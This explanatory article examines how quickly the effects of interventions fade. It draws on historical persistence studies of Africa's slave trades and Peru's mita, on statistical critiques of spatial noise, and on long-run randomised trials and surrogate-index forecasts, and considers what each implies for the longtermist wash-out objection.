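# How fast the effects of interventions wash out over decades and centuries

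## What does it mean for an effect to last, and how is it measured over centuries?

Some effects of a vaccination campaign, a new law or a system of forced labour vanish within a year, and others may still shape incomes centuries later. Economic historians study how long effects last by tracing present differences between places back to distant events. Researchers who evaluate social programmes face the same question when they use early results to predict outcomes decades ahead. It also matters for longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that possible effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. A common objection to longtermism is that effects "wash out", so that after enough time the world looks much the same whether or not anyone acted.

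### Two ways for an effect to end

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Persistence is how long that difference lasts. An effect can therefore end while the thing the intervention created still exists. Suppose a campaign wins a law in 2000 that parliament would otherwise have passed in 2020. The law may stay in force for centuries, but the campaign's effect is twenty extra years of having the law, plus whatever those years led to.

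The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, allows for two ways an effect can end. Something may return the world to its old state, or the same change may have come eventually without the intervention. The second depends on how long the world would have stayed in the alternative state without the intervention, which Tarsney calls complement persistence.

The risk of repeal and the chance of later passage add together. If a law in force has a 1% chance of repeal each year, and a law not yet in force has a 2% chance of passing, the campaign's effect on the probability that the law is in force shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years. Counting only the risk of repeal would give a half-life of about 69 years.

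### Shapes of decay

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same share of what remains each year. An effect that starts at size E₀ then has size E₀ · exp(−rt) after t years. The decay rate r is the share of the remaining effect lost per year, or the yearly chance that something cancels it. The effect, or the chance that it survives, falls by half every ln 2 / r years, which is called the half-life. Tarsney's model of the far future uses this kind of decay.

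Decay can also slow over time. In the formula E₀ / (1 + t/h), the effect first halves after h years, but the next halving takes 2h years and the one after that 4h, so in the long run the effect falls roughly as 1/t. This can happen when parts of an effect fade at different rates, because the fast-fading parts disappear first and leave mostly slow-fading ones.

An effect can also drop to a plateau and stay there, as when a shock moves a society from one stable arrangement to another. The table compares the three shapes, with r at 1% a year, h at 69 years and the plateau at a fifth of the original effect.

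| Shape | Left after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Roughly 1/t | 41% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Plateau at 20% | 49% | 21% | 20% |

After a century, constant decay of 1% a year, 1/t decay and decay to a plateau leave effects so similar that they would be hard to distinguish in noisy historical data. After a millennium, the effect under 1/t decay is more than a thousand times the effect under constant decay. At a constant 1% a year, the total future effect is about 100 years' worth of the original effect. Under 1/t decay, the total grows without limit, though ever more slowly, and with a plateau it grows for as long as the plateau holds.

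### Fading effects and fading forecasts

An effect may fade, or our ability to predict it may fade, and either can happen without the other. Tarsney distinguishes two corresponding doubts. The first is that even a perfectly informed person could do nothing to improve the far future substantially. The second is that such actions exist, but we cannot tell them apart from actions that do harm or make no difference. He finds the second doubt much more plausible.

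His own example of a durable and predictable effect is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground. It will probably still be there in a million years, and it would not have been there otherwise, but its presence does not matter. By contrast, in a system very sensitive to its starting conditions, a small act may alter everything that follows, but nobody can say in which direction. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accordingly holds that answering the wash-out objection requires effects that depend on which path history takes, persist extremely long, and are predictable.

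Historical evidence mainly shows how long effects persist. An economist can show that an event in 1700 still lowers incomes today without showing that anyone at the time could have foreseen that effect.

### Slave exports and African incomes

A persistence study links present differences between places to events or institutions of the distant past. It needs a record of how strongly the event or institution affected each place, a present-day outcome for the same places, and some reason to believe that the places would otherwise have turned out alike. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because nobody can observe how the places would have developed otherwise.

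*The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn, 2008) estimates how many people were taken from each African country in the four slave trades between 1400 and 1900. These trades carried some 18 million people out of the continent, about 12 million of them across the Atlantic. Records of 34,584 Atlantic voyages show how many people were shipped, but not where they were captured. To estimate their origins, Nunn used sale records, plantation inventories, runaway notices and similar documents, which give the ethnic identity of 80,656 people enslaved in the Atlantic trade. For example, if 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the documents listed four people from there for every one from the landlocked country behind it, he would assign 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the landlocked one. He checked the method on three samples that record both port and ethnicity, and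 it placed between 83% and 98% of people correctly.

He then compared slave exports per unit of land with income per person in 2000 across 52 countries, adjusting for colonial power, geography, religion, legal system and natural resources. If the relationship is causal, his estimate implies that slave exports one standard deviation lower would have raised a country's income from the average of $1,249 to $1,864, a gain of about 50%. But on Nunn's logarithmic scale, one standard deviation lower means roughly fifty times fewer people taken from the same area.

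Nunn found that the areas with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, tended to lose the most people to the slave trade. This is evidence against the rival explanation that the poorest societies sold the most slaves and stayed poor. The Portuguese were able to trade with the Kongo kingdom because it had a central government, a currency and markets, while violent resistance in Gabon kept the trade there small.

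Nunn also used distance to the slave markets as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect present income only through its effect on slave exports. He argues that plantations arose in the Caribbean because sugar grew there, not because Africa was near. This method gives estimates about twice as large as the ordinary ones, or larger. But once he adjusts for geography, the distances predict slave exports only weakly, and in one version the confidence interval has no limits, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

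One of Nunn's charts compares average incomes from 1950 onward in the 26 countries with the highest slave exports and the 26 with the lowest. The low-export group was richer throughout, but the gap widened, most visibly after the late 1960s, when most of the countries had become independent. Nunn suggests that the slave trades had left weak states behind them, and that this mattered less while colonial governments ruled. If he is right, an effect can be partly hidden for decades and then grow.

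With only 52 countries he could not identify the mechanism, and he calls that part of his work exploratory. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, tested one possible mechanism, mistrust, using data on individuals. Raiders took most slaves early on, but later neighbours, friends and relatives also tricked and sold one another, so being suspicious would have helped people protect themselves. They matched slave exports by ethnic group to a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 countries. People whose ancestors' group had lost more members trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and fellow citizens less. An increase of one standard deviation in slave exports was associated with trust that was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower, a modest difference for any one person.

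Nunn and Wantchekon also asked whether the mistrust persists through people's beliefs or through their surroundings. People who move keep their beliefs but leave the local courts and councils behind. So they compared the effect of the history of a person's ethnic group with that of the history of the place where the person now lives. Both affected mistrust, but the group's history had at least twice as large an effect.

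They could not tell whether the effect had reached a plateau or was still dying out. The slave trade may have pushed some societies into a lasting state of low trust, in which mistrust and weak institutions reinforce each other, and this would produce a plateau. But they also cite research on Germany, where 45 years of division left differences in political attitudes that economists expected to take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey, so on that comparison a temporary effect could easily still be visible.

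### The mita boundary

Whole countries differ in more ways than a study can adjust for. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) makes a much narrower comparison, between communities on either side of the boundary of the mita, a forced-labour system that the Spanish government ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities inside the boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities outside it did not have to send anyone.

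If everything else changes only gradually across the mita boundary, then the mita caused any sudden jump in living standards there. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and population also change abruptly, so Dell studied only a stretch in southern Peru where they do not. She used districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary for most of her estimates. Spanish tax assessments of the local population from 1572, just before the mita began, show no significant difference in tax rates between the two sides.

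Dell estimates that household consumption in 2001 was around 25% lower in former mita districts, and that stunted growth among schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common, against a regional average of 40%. The stunting estimate uses the heights of more than 100,000 children. The consumption estimate comes from a far smaller household survey. When Dell adjusts for location in the most flexible way, the consumption gap stays about as large but is no longer statistically significant.

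Dell also has measurements from the years in between, which is rare. Some are of haciendas, large estates with a resident labour force. Spanish officials kept these out of mita districts because landowners competed with the mines for workers. In 1689 a mita district had about 11 fewer haciendas than it would have had without the mita. Around 1845 the share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was about 20 percentage points lower in mita districts, and in 1940 the equivalent gap in the rural population was about 12 points. The mita also seems to have lowered literacy in 1876 and years of schooling in 1940, but by 2001 the evidence for any difference in schooling was weak.

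Former mita districts have around 30 metres less regional road per square kilometre than districts outside the mita area, in a region where the average is 34, and fewer of their farmers sell produce at market. Dell suggests that landowners outside the mita area had secure property and political connections, and used them to get roads built. The Peruvian government ordered the break-up of the haciendas in 1969, but the roads stayed. The mita's effect may therefore have lasted first through differences in landownership and then through differences in roads. Dell offers the link from landowners to roads as a hypothesis, based more on historical accounts than on the boundary comparison.

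Men fled the mita draft, and many settled in neighbouring districts. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in mita districts than in their neighbours, which they interpret as evidence of past migration. If the more capable or better-off were more likely to leave, part of today's gap between the districts comes from differences in who lives there, and the mita harmed the districts more than it harmed the descendants of the people who had lived in them.

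### Why one measurement gives no decay rate

Suppose these estimates hold up against the statistical criticism that Morgan Kelly and others have since made of persistence studies. They still do not tell us how fast the effects fade. A decay rate needs two sizes and the time between them, and a study of present-day outcomes supplies only the later size. Under constant-rate decay,

half-life = t · ln 2 / ln(original size / present size).

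An effect that is still visible after 200 years has a half-life of 200 years if it began at twice its present size, and about 60 years if it began at ten times its present size. The present-day measurement is the same in both cases, but over the next 200 years the first effect will fall to half its present size and the second to a tenth. If the effect instead reached a plateau long ago, it will not fall at all.

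Arithmetic sometimes limits how fast an effect can have faded. A consumption gap of 25% can never have been more than four times as large, because consumption can't fall below zero. If that gap has shrunk at a constant rate since 1812, its half-life is at least about 95 years. But this limit assumes steady shrinkage, which may not hold, since the income gap Nunn found widened over time.

Earlier measurements help more. Dell's hacienda figures for 1845 and 1940, taken at face value, imply that the gap had a half-life of roughly 115 years, though the margins of error are wide and the two sources count slightly different populations. The 1969 reform then eliminated the rest of the gap within a few years, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier figures.

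## Do the centuries-long effects survive statistical checks, and do they fade?

A half-life calculated from a present-day gap means little if the historical event did not cause the gap. Since 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many published effects of the distant past may be geographic coincidences. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, but persistence studies often treat each one as independent evidence.

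### How a map can produce a false result

Economists usually judge an estimated effect by its t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). If there is no effect and the observations are independent, the t-statistic is above 2 or below -2 about 5% of the time, and economists treat 2 in either direction as the threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect.

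Persistence studies often report t-statistics far above the usual significance threshold of about 2. In slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020), Kelly counted 14 out of 25 studies with a t-statistic above 3.3, including six above 5.1. Chance alone should produce a t-statistic above 3.3 about once in a thousand tries. Researchers who try many combinations of variables might push a t-statistic past 2, but they would struggle to reach 5 that way.

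Geographic trends can produce misleading correlations. Many things in Italy change steadily from north to south, and Europe does better than sub-Saharan Africa on most measures of welfare. If a historical variable and a modern outcome both rise from south to north, a regression will link them even if they are unrelated.

Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, can make unrelated variables look related even without a trend. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, compares the incomes of towns to heights in a landscape. Rich towns tend to have rich neighbours, so the landscape has a few broad hills and hollows. Medieval heresy trials would form a similar landscape. There is a fair chance that the hills of one will happen to lie over the hills or hollows of the other, and each such overlap includes dozens of towns. The usual formula for the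 standard error treats those towns as independent observations, so it understates the uncertainty.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value from two independently generated patterns, with realistic resemblance between neighbours and no trend. One pair gave a t-statistic of −3.8, with a nominal p-value of 0.0001. Over many repetitions, 38% of the t-statistics were beyond 2, 21% were beyond 3 and 8% were beyond 4. To keep false positives to 5%, a researcher would have needed a t-statistic threshold of 4.4. For estimating an average, the 250 towns gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

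Resemblance between nearby places can produce many t-statistics above 2 even if it doesn't reach very far. Kelly's 2019 simulations imply that, on a map the size of Germany, about 20% of t-statistics exceed 2 if the resemblance dies out after some 60 kilometres, and nearly half do if it dies out after 180.

### The critique and the first defence

In a 2019 paper, Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced each historical variable with artificial noise that had a similar spatial structure, and in most studies the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history. He judged about a quarter of the results robust. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied three basic checks for spatial trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known ones were no longer statistically significant.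 Studies with a credible natural experiment did no better than simple regressions.

Hans-Joachim Voth, an economic historian and co-author of one of the criticised studies, replied in *Persistence* (2020) that Kelly had tested the wrong regressions. Kelly had used the first one in each paper, which usually shows the relationship without controls. Voth cites Becker and Woessmann's study, which links Protestantism to education in nineteenth-century Prussia. In their simplest regression, spatial noise beats the real variable 56% of the time. Once they control for longitude, latitude, distance to Berlin and 35 districts, it does so only 1% of the time.

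Voth also objected that Kelly had picked the weakest of several outcomes in Voth's study with Nico Voigtländer, which links massacres of Jews during the Black Death to antisemitism in interwar Germany. He thought the problem could be dealt with by a standard correction that Timothy Conley devised in 1999, which allows for correlation between places up to a chosen distance.

The complaint about controls was fair, and Kelly addressed it in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (2021) by using the regressions with the full set of controls from twenty studies. He still found few that did much better than noise. He also found that the accepted corrections give very different results. For one study with an uncorrected t-statistic of 2.5, the corrected figure ranged from 0.9 to about 2.5, depending on the method and its settings. In the 2024 paper, Conley and Kelly report that Conley's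 own correction helps but still produces far too many false positives when spatial correlation is strong.

### Testing thirty studies

Conley and Kelly took one leading regression, with full controls, from each of 30 studies. They released the results as a working paper and published the final version in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

Their placebo test compares the real historical variable with made-up ones. They remove the broad trends from the real variable and estimate how similar neighbouring places are in what is left. Then they generate many artificial variables with the same degree of similarity between neighbours, rerun the regression with each, and count how often the t-statistic is as extreme as the real one. Shuffling the real values among places, for example by giving Sweden's value to Argentina, would not work because it would destroy the similarity between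 neighbours that causes the problem.

The placebos also show whether a study's standard errors are large enough. If they are, about 5% of the artificial histories should be significant at the 5% level. In 21 of the 24 original regressions that Conley and Kelly could check this way, more than 10% were significant.

The synthetic-outcome test replaces the modern outcome with a trend plus spatially correlated noise, then measures how often the real historical variable appears to explain this artificial outcome as well as it explains the true one. For 14 of the 30 original regressions, the test could not reject the possibility that the modern outcome was only trend and noise.

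Next they added simple controls for trends but kept each study's own standard errors. The controls were latitude and world region for worldwide studies, and a quadratic in longitude and latitude for smaller areas. With these controls, 20 of the 30 results were still significant at the 5% level.

Their full procedure is stricter. It fits a flexible surface over the map, which can follow trends that a quadratic formula would miss. For literacy in nineteenth-century Germany, the surface alone accounts for about 80% of the variation. The procedure then calculates standard errors from a few very large blocks of territory, usually four. Towns just across a border from each other are still similar, but most towns are far from any border, so the blocks are nearly independent. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at 5%, and 2 more at 10%. Of the two significant at 5%, one links the intensity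 of the Spanish Inquisition to local income today, and the other links the punishment of tricksters in traditional folklore to present-day trust.

The table gives p-values for six of the 30 findings.

| Finding | Original regression | Simple trends added | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.19 |
| Slave exports and national income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
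| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Protestantism and literacy | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 0.002 | 0.829 | 0.23 |

The mita result is the least surprising, since Dell had already found that the consumption gap was not statistically significant with her most flexible adjustment for location. Conley and Kelly did not test her estimate for stunted growth, which uses far more data. But if the consumption gap could be zero, the minimum half-life of 95 years calculated from a gap of 25% no longer holds.

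Nunn's result on income is closer to statistical significance than 0.24 suggests. Once the surface is included, the incomes of neighbouring African countries show no remaining correlation, so Conley and Kelly consider ordinary standard errors adequate. These give a p-value of 0.09. Conley and Kelly also controlled for malaria, which may explain part of the change.

The finding on mistrust was unaffected by the simple trends but then collapsed. Again, Conley and Kelly changed more than the method, adding indicators for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria. They tested the link between slave exports and trust, but not the evidence from people who had moved away from their group's homeland. That evidence may be less exposed to the problem. Sevilla (2021), in a critical review also titled *Persistence*, points out that migration mixes people of different ancestry in the same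 place, which reduces some of the resemblance between neighbours.

### What a failed test means

Failing these tests does not show that an effect has faded. The effect may never have existed, or it may be as large as ever but impossible to measure with the available data. Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". With four blocks, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant at 5%, so their procedure will often miss moderate but real effects. They tested only one regression from each paper, and they warn that others in the same paper may hold up better.

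But regional differences are another reason for caution about the original estimates. When Conley and Kelly split the data into regions, 18 of the 27 studies they could examine had at least one region where the effect was the opposite of the overall result.

More recent work on spatial statistics mostly supports Kelly's side. Becker, Boll and Voth (2025), in *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, state that the usual corrections fail when spatial dependence is strong enough, which is hard to reconcile with Voth's confidence in them five years earlier. In their example, two unrelated simulated variables across 722 American commuting zones produce a t-statistic of 4.05 even after a correction. Their software, described in the *Stata Journal* in 2026, implements Müller and Watson's tests for such extreme dependence, along with a remedy that uses differences between places instead of levels. *Recent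 developments in spatial econometrics* (2026) likewise treats Müller and Watson's result as the spatial counterpart of a long-known problem with trending time series. Becker and colleagues demonstrate the remedy on data about social mobility in the United States, so their results don't show whether any particular persistence study holds up.

Joseph Francis has separately challenged the data behind the pogrom study, one of the few with a p-value below 0.1. He recoded its historical sources with large language models and called the results fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply in *Persistence Perpetuated* that his coding contains many errors, and that even with his data the results stay similar in size and remain significant for most of the individual outcomes.

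Better statistics may be unable to settle such cases. Huang (2026), in *The Spatial Confounding Endgame*, considers an unmeasured factor that varies across the map and influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. He proves that, for data on a regular grid of fixed resolution, an effect of any size, in either direction, can fit the observations equally well unless the researcher knows the spatial pattern of the unexplained variation. The theorem does not apply directly to most persistence studies, which seldom use regular grids, but they face the same kind of difficulty. Huang suggests addressing it with stronger assumptions or additional information, such as a natural experiment or observations over time.

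### Effects measured at several dates

Estimating a decay rate also requires observations over time. Jerven and Suesse (2025), in *On the Persistence of Persistence*, object that economists usually connect a distant cause to a present outcome and assume that the link held throughout. They tested that assumption with annual data for 48 African countries from 1900 to 2015, using inflation-adjusted revenue per person from direct taxes and sales taxes. A government can raise such taxes only if it can count and assess its population, so this revenue roughly indicates how capable the state was in each year.

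They then checked whether six factors from the persistence literature had a consistent effect on this measure. Population density and the identity of the colonial power did not. The results for precolonial centralisation and ethnic division were mixed. The results for slave exports and the death rate of European settlers, which one theory links to the institutions that colonisers set up, were closer to what the theories predict. That gives some support to Nunn's view that the slave trades left weak states behind. But the comparison covers at most 48 countries, many of them neighbours, so Kelly's objection applies here too.

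Checking intermediate dates can also expose a doubtful result. Comin, Easterly and Gong found that countries with more advanced technology in 1000 BC are richer today. Voth, who defends the field, found this puzzling because technology in 1000 BC poorly predicts conditions in the year 0 or in 1500. An effect that is weak for 2,500 years and then becomes strong needs a special explanation. In Conley and Kelly's tests, simple controls for world region and latitude removed the effect.

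A country's income predicts its later income less well as time passes, but the decline is slow. Voth reports that income per person in 1500 still explains 20% of the variation in income between countries in 1998, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. If the correlation has declined at a constant rate, its half-life is roughly 430 years. Under the standard model of economic growth, poor countries would catch up within a few decades. However, the 430-year figure doesn't measure how long the effect of any event lasts, because some countries may have been rich at both dates thanks to the same harbours or climate, which no intervention in 1500 would have produced.

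In a very stable world, disturbances die out, and so do the effects of interventions. Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied Japanese cities after the Second World War and, according to Voth, found that even the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not significantly shift where people lived and worked. The pattern of cities persisted, which means the bombs' effect on it faded. But other local shocks have had lasting effects on where economic activity takes place, including the division of Germany and the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and other public works in the United States.

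Michaels and Rauch (2018), whom Voth also discusses, compared what became of Roman towns in Britain and France. Britain's towns collapsed after the legions left, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, they tended to appear in places with better access to rivers and the sea. French towns never disappeared, so many stayed where the Romans had put them, even where the site had become a poor one. The Roman choice of sites thus lost much of its influence in Britain within a few centuries but kept it far longer in France. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the sites alone, because it depended on the later collapse of Britain's towns.

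Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found that before 1945 the East of Germany already had lower church attendance, more women in work and more Communist voters than the West. Part of the gap in attitudes therefore predates the division of the country, and it need not close as the effects of Communist rule fade. Estimates of how fast East and West German attitudes are converging can mislead because they assume that the two populations were alike before 1945.

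Effects may also vanish and return. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683. Ochsner and Roesel (2017) found that the affected towns voted no further to the right than others during the twentieth century. After the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning in 2005 against Turkish membership of the European Union, its support rose more in those towns than elsewhere. Depending on the period studied, data from 1990 or from recent elections alone would have suggested either that the effect was gone or that hostility had lasted unbroken for three centuries.

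Giuliano and Nunn argue that people hold on to tradition more where their ancestors lived in a stable climate, because old customs are a better guide when conditions change little. If so, decay rates would differ between societies in a partly predictable way. The evidence is not strong. In Conley and Kelly's tests, the p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.280 with simple trends, and to 0.07 under the full procedure.

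Sevilla's 2021 review of seven persistence studies concluded that it was unclear whether their effects usually hold steady, wane or grow. The question is still open. Jerven and Suesse found that the effects of different causes developed differently over time, and nobody has measured the effects of a representative set of past events at successive dates.

The published studies are a poor substitute for such a set, because journals rarely print findings of no effect. Voth gives the example that there are good reasons to expect more traditional attitudes to women today in places that persecuted more witches, yet he knew of no paper that shows this and suspects that the link cannot be proved. Small studies that find a statistically significant effect also tend to overstate its size. Sevilla estimates that a significant result from a study like Nunn's, with its 52 countries, would overstate the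 true effect about threefold on average. If an effect had shrunk to a tenth of its original size over 200 years, its half-life would be 60 years, but a study that overstated the remaining effect threefold would give a half-life of about 115 years.

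## How well do early results predict effects decades later?

Persistence studies have to guess what places would have been like without the historical event. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) largely avoids this problem because it assigns an intervention by chance, so the people who missed out show what would have happened to the others without it. Researchers who return to both groups every few years can see whether the effect grows or fades. But Bouguen, Huang and colleagues found in *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* that few trials in poor countries have had a long-run follow-up.

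### Three long follow-ups

In 2008 Uganda gave thousands of young people about $400 each to start skilled trades. Four years later they earned 38% more than the control group and worked 17% more. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman et al., 2020) found that by the ninth year the two groups had converged in employment, earnings and consumption. The grantees' investment had levelled off, while the control group had raised its income through small businesses and casual labour. Complement persistence was low, because people without a grant did not stay as poor. A study that followed only the grantees could easily have missed that the effect had faded.

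A programme in West Bengal, India, also made a one-time transfer, but its effects grew for the first seven years and were still there in year ten. It gave very poor households an asset, along with training, savings and some support for consumption. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed the households for ten years and found gains of 0.6 standard deviations in consumption and 0.3 in income. One main reason the effects lasted was that these households moved into better-paid wage work more often, especially by migrating.

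In Kenya, researchers introduced deworming drugs to 75 schools in random order, then compared children who had more years of treatment with children who had fewer. *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*, a review of research up to 2013, reports that school attendance rose by six percentage points. Ten years later, according to *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, longer treatment in childhood had raised women's chances of having gone to secondary school by 25% and men's working hours by 17%.

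The Kenyan gains are surprisingly large compared with the usual short-run effects of mass deworming. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of treatment programmes for neglected tropical diseases, describes a long dispute over those short-run effects. One recent meta-analysis estimates an average weight gain of 0.11 kilograms, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, and another estimates 0.13 kilograms. A prediction of adult working hours based on weight gain would have been almost no change. Either the drugs helped through something other than weight, or the Kenyan follow-up overstates the benefit.

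No single decay rate fits these trials. The Ugandan grants looked like a clear success after four years, but their effect had disappeared by year nine. The Indian effect was still growing for most of those five years.

### The surrogate index

Policymakers can seldom wait ten years for a result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, devised a way to predict long-run effects from several short-run outcomes, which they call surrogates. The final version appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in September 2025. The method needs a trial with short-run results and a separate dataset that records both short-run and long-run outcomes for other people. It has three steps:

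1. In the separate dataset, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run ones. For example, it might predict earnings at 30 from test scores, attendance and health at 10.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the trial, which gives each child a predicted income at 30.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's. If the averages are $10,400 and $10,000, the estimated long-run effect is $400.

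The main assumption is that the programme affects long-run outcomes only through the short-run outcomes that were measured. Two children with the same scores, attendance and health at 10 must have the same expected income at 30, whether or not they were in the programme. If the programme also made children more confident, and confidence raises earnings, the index misses that part of the benefit. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in both datasets.

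The index can also overestimate long-term effects. People who earn more today tend to earn more in five years, partly because of lasting differences in skill or family background. A model fitted to such data would treat a rise in earnings caused by a grant as if it reflected those differences, and might have predicted that the Ugandan gains would continue. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that if good early results attract further investment, the model attributes the effects of that investment to the early results. To correct for this, the paper estimates the effect of the later investments and removes it from the historical data before building the index.

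### A test on nine trials

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine development trials whose long-run results were already available. For each trial, they estimated the long-run effect directly, then predicted it from the early outcomes without using the trial's long-run results, and compared the two. They repeated this with different surrogates, prediction methods and observational datasets.

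Whatever the prediction method, the index underestimated effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Bernard and colleagues suggest that this happened because some of the benefit ran through outcomes that nobody had measured, and because the prediction models were biased. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is sensible on average, but predictions for some individual programmes will be too high, since the errors in a closely related analysis of eight trials had a standard deviation of 0.133, almost three times the average bias.

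Some evidence suggested that the index works better for simpler interventions. Models that predicted long-run outcomes more accurately in the observational data did not give less biased estimates of the treatment effect. This makes the method hard to check in advance, because a model can accurately predict who will be rich at 30 and still miss how a particular programme makes people richer. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the bias grows with the length of the forecast.

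The index gave more precise estimates than waiting to measure the long-run effects directly. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large, a gain in precision that would otherwise take nearly four times as many participants. The index is more precise because it excludes the many chance events later in life that affect people's incomes but have nothing to do with the early outcomes.

### How much weight should a distant forecast get?

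Bernard then asked how quickly such forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. His post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, uses a model by the economist Duncan Webb. Before seeing any forecast, a decision-maker believes that an intervention's effect in a given year is most likely to be around zero, with some spread on either side. This belief is the prior, and its variance measures the spread. The forecast equals the true effect plus random error, and the variance of that error is the forecast noise. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the effect is the forecast multiplied by a weight:

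weight at time t = prior variance / (prior variance + forecast noise at time t).

An exact forecast gets a weight of 1. When the variance of a forecast's noise equals the prior variance, the weight is one half, so a forecast benefit of 100 becomes an expected benefit of 50.

To measure the noise, Bernard used eight trials that lasted between 5 and 20 years, including the ones in Uganda, India and Kenya. He corrected the surrogate-index forecasts for their average bias, which was 0.047 standard deviations in this dataset, and squared the remaining errors. He then compared forecasts of the same result made from different amounts of data. Comparing long forecasts with short ones across different results could mislead, because researchers may make long-range forecasts only about things that are easy to predict. For instance, a researcher can predict deworming's effect on income in year 10 from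 the first two years of data or from the first six, which gives forecasts eight and four years ahead.

The noise rose by 0.0009 for each extra year. For the prior variance Bernard used 0.054, the variance of the actual long-run effects in the trials. For the weight to fall to 10%, the noise must reach nine times the prior variance, or 0.486. At 0.0009 a year this takes 540 years, and Bernard's unrounded figures give 561. The weight falls to 1% after 6,168 years. (The post's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, which do not match its own table of results.)

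On the same figures, the weight is 1 / (1 + t/62), which has the 1/t shape of decay and first halves after about 62 years. If someone forecasts a constant benefit every year for a million years, the weighted total is about 600 years' worth of that benefit. The weight measures only how far to trust the forecast, so the real effect in year 561 may not have shrunk at all.

Bernard also calculated the dates under other assumptions:

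| How forecast noise grows | Weight falls to 10% | Weight falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred estimate, 0.0009 a year | 561 years | 6,168 years |
| Upper end of its 95% interval, 0.0031 a year | 158 years | 1,735 years |
| Without matching forecasts of the same result, 0.0026 a year | 187 years | 2,047 years |
| Upper end of that interval, 0.0058 a year | 84 years | 923 years |
| Ever faster growth | 68 years | 337 years |
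| Ever slower growth | 13,276 years | 484,318 years |

The curves in the last two rows are arbitrary. They raise time to the power of 3/2 or 2/3 and meet the straight line at year 1, so by year 20, where the data end, they already differ from each other twelvefold. If they met the line at year 20 instead, the weight would reach 10% after roughly 185 years with the 3/2 power and 3,000 years with the 2/3 power, which is a narrower range but still a sixteenfold one.

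### Can twenty years of data support the estimate?

The 95% interval for the yearly rise in noise runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031. Forecasts presumably do not become more accurate at longer horizons, so the negative values can be ignored. But the interval includes zero, which would mean the weight never falls. So even if noise grows linearly, the trials are compatible with anything from a 10% weight after 158 years to no decline at all.

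The evidence also covers a short time. Of the eight trials, only the Colombian cash-transfer trial (12 years) and the Kenyan deworming trial (20 years) lasted longer than nine years. The 561-year figure is 28 times as long as the longest trial, and Bernard calls the assumption that the trend continues "heroic". Events such as wars, migrations or changes of political system may add new errors over centuries that are barely visible over two decades.

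The trials are not typical either. Bernard points out that researchers may be more likely to pay for a long follow-up when the early effects were large and seemed likely to last. If such effects are easier to predict, his estimate of how fast noise grows is too low. He could also measure and remove the average bias only because he already had the true results, which are not available to someone forecasting what effects a new programme will have in 2100.

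The prior matters as much as the noise. Bernard kept the prior variance constant, which assumes that an intervention is as likely to have a large effect in 10,000 years as in 10. If possible effects spread out over time because some interventions start processes that compound, the prior variance should grow. The weight never falls if the prior variance grows in proportion to the noise, and it never drops below one half if the prior variance gains the same 0.0009 each year as the noise.

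A commenter on the post argued for the opposite change, saying that his actions could do far more in 10 years than in 10 million. If effects fade by 1% a year, their variance shrinks by about 2% a year. If the noise also grows as before, the weight falls to 10% after about 90 years instead of 561. How much to trust a forecast therefore depends partly on how long effects last, and Bernard's model requires an assumption about that.

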